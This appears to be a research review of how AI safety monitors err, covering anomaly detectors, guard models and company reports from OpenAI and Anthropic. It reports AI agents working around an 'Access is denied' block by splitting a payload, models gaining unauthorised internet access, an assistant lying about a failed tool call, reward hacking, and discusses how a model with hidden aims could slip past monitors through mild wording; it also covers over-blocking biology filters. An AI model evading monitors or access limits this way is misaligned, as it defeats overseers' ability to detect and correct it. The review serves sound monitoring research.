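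Detectors with separate profiles also raise some false alarms. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, monitored a printing program on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for two weeks. Their detector raised about one false alarm per 100 print jobs, using a profile built from 700 jobs and a threshold that caught the one attack they had. Doubling the number of jobs in the profile halved that rate. Some alarms came from harmless but uncommon circumstances, such as a user printing a link that pointed to another file, or a machine with a different configuration. Others came from real faults, such as a full disk, which the researchers thought an administrator would want to know about.

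Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behaviour, which a program usually shows, from legal behaviour, which is everything its code permits. Their detector is designed to flag behaviour that is legal but not normal, which includes honest work on a new subject. Normal behaviour also varies between sites. When the researchers profiled the same printing program at the University of New Mexico and at another site, only 141 short sequences of calls appeared in both profiles, making up 40% of one and 29% of the other.

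The detector would also miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, because the programs would then run normally. Schwarz cites both papers as early evidence that the patterns available to a detector may not show whether an action is legitimate.

### Likelihood scores and the background correction

A profile of this kind records only whether a sequence has occurred before. A likelihood score also measures how probable it is. A model trained on ordinary records gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score adds up the logarithms:

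log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x is the record and T is its number of tokens. A lower score means a more unusual record. Because every token lowers the total, long records tend to look unusual, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which averages over tokens:

perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T)

Averaging removes the simplest effect of length but not the effect of subject. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed how far an irrelevant feature can distort a likelihood. A model they trained on small pictures of clothing generally gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, so using low likelihood to detect the digits produced an AUROC of 0.089, far worse than chance. The likelihood mostly followed the share of black background pixels. Similarly, a model trained on DNA from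 ten classes of bacteria separated them from newly discovered classes with an AUROC of only 0.626, because its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C.

Their correction treats each input as a background part and a meaningful part that occur independently. It subtracts the score of a second model, p₀, which has learned only the background:

log ratio = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

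Ren and colleagues trained the background model on copies of the same data in which they had randomly replaced some of the letters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements damage the detailed patterns but largely preserve the overall composition. If both models give the background the same probability, that probability cancels out.

In a hypothetical example, a model of one company's work assigns a probability of 0.5 to software repair as a subject and 0.001 to malware. It assigns 0.2 to the steps of honest work and 0.01 to the steps of misconduct. The background model assigns the same probabilities to the subjects, but it does not distinguish honest work from misconduct and assigns 0.05 to the steps of either.

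| Record | Likelihood, p | Background, p₀ | p / p₀ | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the software properly | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Doctor the failing test | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Analyse malware after a break-in | 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Adapt malware for an attack | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.2 | −1.6 |

The honest malware analysis is 25 times less likely than the doctored test, so any threshold on likelihood alone that flags the doctored test also flags the malware analysis. The log ratio is 1.4 for both honest records and −1.6 for both dishonest ones, so a threshold of zero separates them.

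In the real experiments the correction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for the pictures, but only from 0.626 to 0.755 for the bacteria. At a detection rate of 80%, the false alarm rate for bacteria fell from 66% to 47%, which would still be far too high for a monitor.

The correction could also fail when an agent's subject is unfamiliar, because the subject cancels out only if both models give it the same low probability. Suppose the background model gives malware a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The ratio for the honest analysis falls from 4 to 0.4, below the threshold, and the false alarm returns. This could easily happen with a background model trained on randomly altered text, since that training raises the probability it gives to out-of-place words. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could have the same problem, in which researchers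 compare a fine-tuned language model with the general-purpose model it came from. The general-purpose model was trained on plenty of text about malware, so it would give the subject a higher probability than a model of the company's usual work would.

### A change of background or a change of meaning

Whether a detector reacts to subject matter depends partly on how it measures novelty. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide a text's features into background features, which are unrelated to the label a classifier has to predict, and semantic features, which help to predict it. For a classifier that judges whether a review is favourable, switching from films to restaurants is a background shift. A semantic shift occurs when a text belongs to a new category that the classifier has no label for.

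The researchers compared two detectors. One used perplexity from a language model trained on the familiar text. The other used a classifier's confidence in its own prediction, on the assumption that it would be less confident about unfamiliar cases. These are some of the AUROCs for telling unfamiliar text from familiar text:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
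| Short film reviews | Longer film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the opinion | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

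Perplexity detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than confidence did, but confidence was better on both of the main semantic shifts. Sensitivity to background can cause false alarms about text that the classifier handles well. The perplexity detector identified the business reviews almost perfectly as unfamiliar, yet the classifier trained on short film reviews was 94.4% accurate on them, slightly better than its 93.8% on film reviews.

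The edited reviews come closest here to matched pairs. People changed as little as possible to reverse each reviewer's opinion, so subject and style stayed the same, and perplexity did barely better than chance. A perplexity-based monitor might likewise flag an honest malware investigation and pass a doctored test written in everyday programming language. Perplexity also handles repetition poorly. When the researchers added the same empty phrase five times to each text, the altered texts looked *more* familiar than the originals, with an AUROC of 0.196.

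Confidence-based detectors can respond to topic. In the news experiment, topic was the label, so a new topic was a semantic shift. For a monitor that predicts harm, topic should be background, but only if harm is equally common on every topic in the training data. When most of the harmful examples concern hacking, hacking becomes a semantic feature, as football did for the classifier of abusive tweets. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aims to identify the kind of shift instead of only reporting that an input is unusual.

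### Detectors for prompts, answers and internal states

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, but some results are hard to interpret because the harmful and harmless texts cover different subjects. Ganguly and colleagues built a detector from about 40,000 harmless prompts, using sentence embeddings from three models. At a 95% detection rate, its false alarm rates on two collections of abusive tweets were 2.0% and 3.5%, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best rival methods.

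The harmless examples in those tests came from the same collections of prompts as the training data, so a detector that could only tell tweets from instructions to a chatbot would also have done well. The AUROC of 0.996 on harmful requests about code may also reflect subject matter rather than harm, since the researchers compared those requests with general harmless prompts and not with harmless requests about code. They also count "off-topic queries" among the things the detector should catch, so flagging an unfamiliar subject is correct by their definition. However, they report 75% fewer over-refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so alarming wording alone seems to set off this detector less often than those methods.

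*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests an anomaly detector on unfamiliar subjects. The detector learns to reconstruct the internal states that safe inputs produce, and treats a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. Harmless questions from MMMU, a collection of university-level problems with images, received anomaly scores comparable to those of familiar safe prompts, even though MMMU's topics are far from the training data. An unfamiliar subject therefore does not necessarily raise the score, at least when the subject is academic and not in itself alarming.

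Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to separating unusual behavior from unusual input. They trained two small models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on the models' internal states for easy questions with four of the correct-answer names, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. Both normal and faulty test cases had harder questions and new names, so a detector could not tell them apart by difficulty alone.

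One of the main detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an internal state lies from the average and gives less weight to directions in which states usually vary:

distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the new state, μ is the average, and Σ describes the usual variation. The average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was generally good on arithmetic. The detectors for Llama averaged 0.494 on questions about city populations and 0.528 on questions about the sentiment of a text, which is about chance, even though the model had learned to behave differently on those questions.

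An earlier version of the data used one name for each kind of behaviour. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder or stayed the same on all but one task, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the name. The name, like a topic, was a feature of the input that happened to accompany the behaviour. The study reports AUROC but not false alarm rates on new kinds of harmless tasks.

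Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined anomaly detectors with a guard model in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained the guard on a restricted set of conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the set left out. At a low false alarm rate on familiar harmless conversations, the best combination raised average detection from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

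The tests separate unusual prompts from unusual responses. In the three response sets, which cover scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the assistant's final answer is new, so a detector that succeeds there can't be relying on the subject of the request. Results on the prompt sets are more ambiguous. In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds, but in the test a call fails and the assistant lies about it. The anomaly detector flags the conversation because the failure is unfamiliar, so it might also flag an assistant that honestly reported the same failure.

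The 45% figure doesn't account for such mistakes, because the researchers set the threshold on familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the risk and include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili to measure it, though this tests a new language rather than a new subject. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data once people have identified them. Until then, two detectors that can each raise an alarm will usually produce more false alarms than one. Hofmeyr and colleagues made this point about layers of defence in general. If errors are independent, three layers that each miss 30% of attacks together miss only 2.7%, but their false alarms add up.

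### Detectors for agents' records

Few studies of agents' records report what happens to false alarms when harmless work changes. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for applications in which several agents work together, is a partial exception. After a change to the agents in an application, the false alarm rate rose from 25% to 27% and the detection rate fell from 95% to 90%. These effects are small, but a detector that already flags a quarter of harmless runs can't get much worse and still be useful. The test also changed the agents rather than the subject of their work.

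A better way to keep subject out of the score is to ask how unusual the conduct is *for that task*. The probability of a record can be split into two factors:

p(task, conduct) = p(task) × p(conduct | task)

An ordinary anomaly detector scores how likely the task and the agent's behavior are together, so a rare task lowers the score by itself. A detector that scores only how likely the behavior is given the task can accept a rare task carried out in the usual way. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) takes roughly this approach. One part of its detector learns whether the agent's plan fits the task, and another learns whether the plan's steps form a sensible sequence. On test sets with equal numbers of normal and faulty plans, its F1 score was 0.88 to 0.94 (the maximum is 1), compared with at most 0.69 for standard anomaly detectors.

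A detector can have an F1 score of 0.9 on such a set with a 10% false alarm rate, and the comparison doesn't show how the detector handles tasks unlike those it learned from. Those tasks are the difficult case because the second factor is hardest to estimate for rare subjects. A company with records of only three malware investigations has little basis for judging whether a fourth is unusual.

*TrajAD* (2026) addresses the shortage of faulty records by generating them. It alters a correct run partway through, lets the run continue from the error, and trains the detector on both the normal and the faulty versions. Since both come from the same task, their subject matter is little help in telling them apart. However, the detector again depends on examples of what can go wrong, and it may miss misbehaviour unlike the errors in its training data.

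## Misbehaviour that does not sound alarming

In the worked example, false alarms on a sensitive topic reduced detection of misbehaviour in ordinary work. A monitor could also miss that misbehaviour more directly, because if alarming language raises its scores, harm expressed in ordinary terms will score low to begin with. A capable model with hidden aims might benefit from this. Researchers have tested the effect of wording on users' requests, but applying their results to a model with hidden aims requires several assumptions that those tests do not cover.

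### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, started from 647 harmful requests in three public test sets. A language model rewrote them so that each existed in three versions: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it neutrally, and a blunt one that states it outright. Two people each read the three versions of 100 requests. One judged that all three asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%. Since the topic stays the same, a monitor that reacted only to topic would give all three versions the same score.

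Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Seven monitors then scored the same requests. Four were guard models that read the text, and three read Gemma's internal state. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

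| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered by Gemma | Ratio, refused to answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
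| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents little harm, so the detection rate on answered requests matters more, and it can be far lower than the overall rate. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct requests but only 35% of those that Gemma answered. The overall rate was much higher because Gemma refused 89% of the direct requests. AUROC doesn't show this gap either. Even on indirect requests, six of the seven monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.83.

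The paper's title describes some monitors much better than others. For gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model that reasons about a written policy, the difference on indirect requests was small enough to be due to chance, although its ratio on direct requests was 2.0. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3 32B instead of Gemma, the four guards' ratios on indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

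### Why refusals and flags go together

Karne's explanation is that a model is more likely to refuse a request that states its harmful aim plainly, and a monitor is more likely to flag it. The two therefore tend to fail on the same, less explicit requests.

Severity could produce the same pattern if models answered the milder requests and monitors passed them because they were mild. To check this, Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards' results combined, the ratio was above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. For cybersecurity it was 1.18, based on only 37 requests. Severity can still vary within a category, so comparing indirect and blunt versions of the same request gives better evidence. In that comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones.

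The milder versions did not simply ask for less. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a less explicit one. For 86% of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request. Length doesn't explain the flag rates, which rose steadily with explicitness, because the direct versions were the shortest and the indirect ones the longest. The difference between direct and blunt is less certain. The two human readers put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets. In the other sets, they usually ranked a direct version as more explicit than the blunt one.

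Karne also tested Qwen3Guard by adding a direction for explicitness to its internal states, computed as the average difference between its states for blunt and indirect versions of requests. Adding this direction while the guard read indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. A similar direction computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, and a random direction of the same size left it at 26%. Bluntness therefore seems to make this guard more likely to flag a request even when the bluntness carries no information about harm. This supports the explanation, but one intervention on one guard doesn't establish it for monitors in general.

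Mishra and colleagues found a related pattern with a classifier that only counts words. It tended to score harmful prompts higher when a model had refused them than when the model had answered them, with a median AUROC of 0.62 across 15 models. The classifier had no access to the models' internal states, so something in the text must have influenced both its scores and the refusals.

If monitors share a weakness, adding a second one helps less than a developer might expect. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, and 15 pairs missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. With total false alarms held to 1%, the best pair in which either monitor could raise a flag missed 163 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor.

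Training can make the weakness worse, even when it is meant to reduce false alarms. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on ordinary harmless messages and harmful requests in their original wording, it detected 42% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set. Adding 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the set of innocent requests that sound harmful, lowered its false alarm rate on XSTest from 14% to 10%, but also lowered detection of the answered requests to 4%. Karne suggests that the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety because OR-Bench's prompts are often indirect. Training on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness avoided this problem. The guard then detected 89% of the answered requests and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones in indirect wording.

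*AERIC* (2026) suggests that a monitor can also learn something about implicit harm from explicit examples. It describes a monitor of internal states that was trained on explicit harm and tested on dialogue with implicit harm. On each of two test sets, the monitor's AUROC was about 3 percentage points higher than that of the best existing guard, which is a modest gain.

### From wording to a model with hidden aims

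Karne's requests are single English messages from users who want help with something harmful. The concern about an untrusted model is different because the model itself would write most of what the monitor reads. Karne's result would imply that such a model could misbehave unnoticed only if at least three more things were true.

To conceal misbehaviour deliberately, a model would have to know what the monitor reacts to. Karne's study provides no evidence that models know this, since an experimenter arranged the rewording and no model was trying to avoid a flag. But a monitor can miss misbehaviour even when the model lacks this knowledge. An agent that doctors a failing software test may write nothing alarming because software repair is described in ordinary words. Deliberate concealment would matter because it could make the misses systematic.

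The model would also have to complete the harmful task without revealing signs of it. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's written reasoning should reveal a harmful act if the act requires reasoning and that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read. The planning required may range from none for a single bad edit to a lot for a long act of sabotage. A model might hide its plans better if it can control its written reasoning, but *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the relationship between such control and how well a monitor could read the reasoning varied with the task and the test. Karne measured neither ability.

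Finally, the monitor would have to rely on what the model writes rather than what it does. Whether it does so depends on its design, and there is some evidence from agents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalisation in a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model is not trying to deceive it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new offline monitors would have missed one of three main incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, because the monitors accepted the model's account of its situation. This supports the step but does not confirm the explanation based on explicitness, because the account was misleading rather than mildly worded.

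### Monitors that read actions and their effects

The main reply to the concern is that a monitor can judge tool calls and their effects. A command that deletes a database has the same result however the agent describes it. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection and found that they did far better when judging the agent's action than when judging the conversation's content.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor built on this principle. It checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. It is instructed to assess a command's real-world effect instead of its surface text. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's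 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in a later experiment.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the first test, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, so the misses had little to do with vocabulary. Hiding the user's messages reduced the misses but made the monitor block actions that users had plainly requested. A monitor of actions therefore still needs some text to determine whether the user authorised them.

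Records of an action's effects can contain evidence that the transcript leaves out. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, which is specification gaming aimed at a test score. Its system uses records kept by the test infrastructure, including what reached the scoring procedure and how. The system was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that used a loophole from runs in which one was available but unused, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. Similar records would be harder to interpret in open-ended work, because a benchmark has a defined task and a scoring procedure that its developer controls. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some violations cross no technical boundary, so identifying them requires a judgment about what the task meant.

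A monitor might also miss the doctored test because it sees the action but doesn't understand it, and removing its sensitivity to alarming words wouldn't fix that. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 synthetic records of coding agents, about half of which contained reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 when it judged records one at a time and 0.63 when it could compare several. Models were considerably worse at detecting hacks when this required understanding the code's purpose than when the hacks were visible in its form, while people did well on both. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so current monitors may do better.

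In some cases the action contains no evidence of harm. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested a simulated robot on five ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and varied only the reason given. The robot completed at least 95% of the tasks whether the reason was harmful or harmless. Three guard models flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated a harmful purpose, but at most 6% of those that implied one. People recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of the instructions that implied it, though they also judged 10% of the harmless instructions to be harmful.

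Lowering the thresholds helped, but most of the guards had to flag about 10% of harmless robot instructions to stop even half of the implied cases. The test covers one simulated kitchen and 51 harmful reasons, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. But a monitor that saw only the robot's movements could not have distinguished the harmful tasks from the harmless ones, because both required the same movements. Anthropic similarly treats monitoring of actions and monitoring of reasoning as complementary, since monitoring actions can catch a forbidden action whose motive the model conceals, and monitoring reasoning can catch a harmful motive behind an action that looks innocent.

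## What companies report about monitors in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from test sets in which each case was already labelled as harmful or harmless. A company that monitors real work has no such labels and relies on its reviewers' decisions about the cases its monitor flagged. Companies rarely publish either the flagged cases or the decisions. As far as GovAI knew, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released any information about offline monitoring of their internal agents.

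### Alerts from monitors of internal agents

OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026. According to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read an agent's whole session, including its reasoning and tool output, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level.

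Over five months it read tens of millions of coding sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million sessions, OpenAI's monitor wrongly gave a moderate alert to at most 0.005% of harmless sessions, or one in 20,000, even if all 1,000 alerts were mistakes. The false alarm rates on AutoMonitor-Bench were thousands of times higher, but its harmless samples were unusually difficult, and OpenAI's count excludes alerts below moderate severity.

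In one case that OpenAI described, an alert correctly responded to what an agent did, regardless of the subject of its work. The agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, at one point splitting a payload into steps so small that none looked bad by itself. It eventually switched to an approach that obeyed the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own prompt had encouraged the workarounds and changed the prompt, after which similar incidents became rarer.

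Alerts from red-teaming are harder to classify. If a tester coaxes an agent into disabling a safeguard and the monitor flags it, the alert is accurate, and the case is harmless only because the tester was assigned to do this. The alert isn't topic-driven, because the agent's action triggered it. Counting it as a false alarm would overstate the monitor's errors, while counting it as a success would overstate how often the monitor catches misbehaviour that nobody arranged. To calculate the monitor's precision, an outsider would need to know how many of the 1,000 alerts were tests, how many were real misbehaviour and how many were mistakes.

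Anthropic has published how many flagged transcripts its researchers read by hand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company document of that name, describes a second stage that filters out the offline monitors' false positives, leaving about 50 transcripts a week. The company's document covers the period up to mid-July 2026. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the weekly number may have changed.

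OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. These similar rates don't show that the two monitors are equally accurate, because a team that can read 50 transcripts a week could adjust its thresholds and filters until it receives about 50, whether the monitor makes few mistakes or many. In the worked example, the weekly number of reviews stayed the same even though most of them had shifted to the sensitive topic.

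A second stage could reduce that effect or make it worse. Suppose a first monitor wrongly flags 2,000 security transcripts and 500 others. If the second stage judges transcripts by what the agent did, it may discard nearly all of these false alarms, and the topic effect will use some computing time but little of the reviewers' time. If the second stage, like the first, tends to flag alarming subjects, it will discard most of the 500 and pass on many of the 2,000, so security work will take up an even larger share of the reviews. Either could happen in a pipeline that ends with 50 transcripts a week.

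OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can together lead to a result the user would not approve of. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often, but gives no numbers for either version.

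Letting users override pauses saves reviewers' time, and the user often knows whether anyone authorised the work. But the user also wants the job finished and may dismiss a justified alarm. The share of pauses that users override would still be a useful rough measure of false alarms, particularly if OpenAI broke it down by type of work.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's September 2026 account of its models' break-ins to outside systems includes a much larger search. In July the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. To work quickly, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there.

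Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents (agents that work for another agent) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

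| Stage | Transcripts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 481 million | |
| Flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 1.9% |
| Runs that make up the four incidents | 7 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

There are seven runs because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target.

If the initial scan caught every incident and flagged 1.9% of everything else, d/f in the precision formula was about 52, so incidents were about 52 times as common among the flagged transcripts as in the whole collection. That is a large gain for a search that looks for web addresses. But only about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident, so Claude had to eliminate nearly all the rest. With a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude would have passed 92,000 harmless transcripts to people. To pass on only 1,000, it would have needed a rate of about 0.011%. Anthropic's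 summary of the search doesn't include how many transcripts people had to read.

Anthropic calls the search that produced the 9.2 million flags "an intentionally wide net". A flag at the initial stage meant only that a transcript was worth a closer look, so these flags are not false alarms in the usual sense. The missed incident in July shows why a company might prefer a crude, broad scan to a more selective one when a miss would be serious.

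The 1.9% doesn't measure topic bias either. The scan looked for signs of a connection, whatever the subject, so it could flag a cooking transcript that contained a recipe's web address. Security transcripts may contain more web addresses than others, but the published totals don't divide the flags by subject. To look for topic bias, Anthropic would have to compare how often Claude wrongly escalated harmless transcripts on different subjects.

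The search offers some evidence about where serious misbehaviour occurs, which determines how much weight a monitor should give to topic. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, although the wider search covered plenty of other work. This supports a higher initial suspicion score for security transcripts, but only weakly, because there were four incidents and they had a common cause. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations, and a configuration mistake had left internet access open when Claude had been told in its prompts that there was none.

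The prompts also gave Claude a hacking exercise. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The risk may therefore come from an instruction to attack combined with access to real targets. That combination is much narrower than the subject of computer security, and wouldn't apply to an agent that analyses malware after a break-in.

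### Filters for biology and cybersecurity

Companies also run filters on the requests that customers and contractors send to their models. These filters usually check what a person asks for rather than what an agent does on its own initiative, and many block flagged requests immediately.

The most detailed count of flags comes from a review of contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting disabled Anthropic's biology filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting also disabled the filters' logging, so there were no old flags to check. Anthropic instead had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content.

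Claude Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. That left 62, or about 5%. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either a beneficial or harmful purpose.

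The precision of these flags depends on what they were meant to find. The review confirmed no cases of contractors misusing the model among the 62. But if the aim was to find harmful biological content, many of the 378 red-teaming flags were probably correct, because red-teamers ask for such content on purpose.

The label "red-teaming" implies that the activity was authorised, so it made sense to check some of those transcripts. But a sample of 30 was too small to rule out some real misuse. If about 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of them appeared in the sample.

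The review doesn't give a false alarm rate for biology, because its total of 133 million exchanges covers every subject. Assuming for simplicity that each exchange is one transcript and that all 62 remaining flags were mistakes, the false alarm rate for harmless biology was about 0.05% if such work made up one exchange in 1,000, and about 4.7% if it made up one in 100,000. Either rate would describe Claude Sonnet 5 with a particular set of instructions, not the filters that Anthropic normally uses.

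Anthropic has also described a filter that was designed to block queries by topic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When a query set off the classifier, the system sent it to Opus 5, a less capable fallback model.

The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This follows the cost rule described earlier. A fallback is also less disruptive to the user than a refusal, because a weaker model still answers.

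On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had corrected the classifier. Its staff, advised by experts inside and outside the company, had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail. They then produced new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

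About 150 of every 1,000 fallbacks remained after the change. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to catch, the other 850 were false alarms, and the old classifier's precision was at most 15%. This estimate is approximate because Anthropic verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so it may miss some.

The reduction isn't a false alarm rate, however. Calculating one would require Anthropic to also report how many harmless biology questions people asked and how many of those still triggered a fallback.

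A report of false alarms would also have to define "harmless". Anthropic's updated classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A vaccine researcher would call such a block a false alarm, but under Anthropic's rules it is correct. Anthropic intends to serve these researchers through verified-access schemes. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, and Anthropic does acknowledge these blocks as false positives.

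Researchers and other users have complained that monitors block harmless requests. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that harmless requests set off Fable 5's filters while Anthropic was tuning them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a conflict between biological safeguards and legitimate work to prevent disease.

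OpenAI has received similar complaints. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user's post on the company's forum, describes more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine biology tasks. The user argues that broad restrictions add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to equipment, software and computing is already unequal.

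Such accounts are evidence that false alarms happen and show how they disrupt work. A scientist with a deadline can't plan around a tool that might refuse the next step. The accounts don't show how often false alarms happen, because people have little reason to post about requests that went through.

A complaint may also come from someone the filter was meant to stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that gave virologists covert access to Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. The reseller's developers worried that safety blocks would drive away their academic customers, so they built a system to send sensitive requests to a more permissive model. They described the system to Claude as a way to reduce over-refusal, and Claude wrote much of the code.

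Willison (2026) quotes an apology from Anthropic for giving Fable 5 safeguards that users couldn't see. The company had reasoned that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause "very few false positives", but later decided this was the wrong tradeoff. Users can't report a mistake if they don't know a safeguard has acted, so a lack of complaints about an invisible filter is weak evidence that it is accurate.

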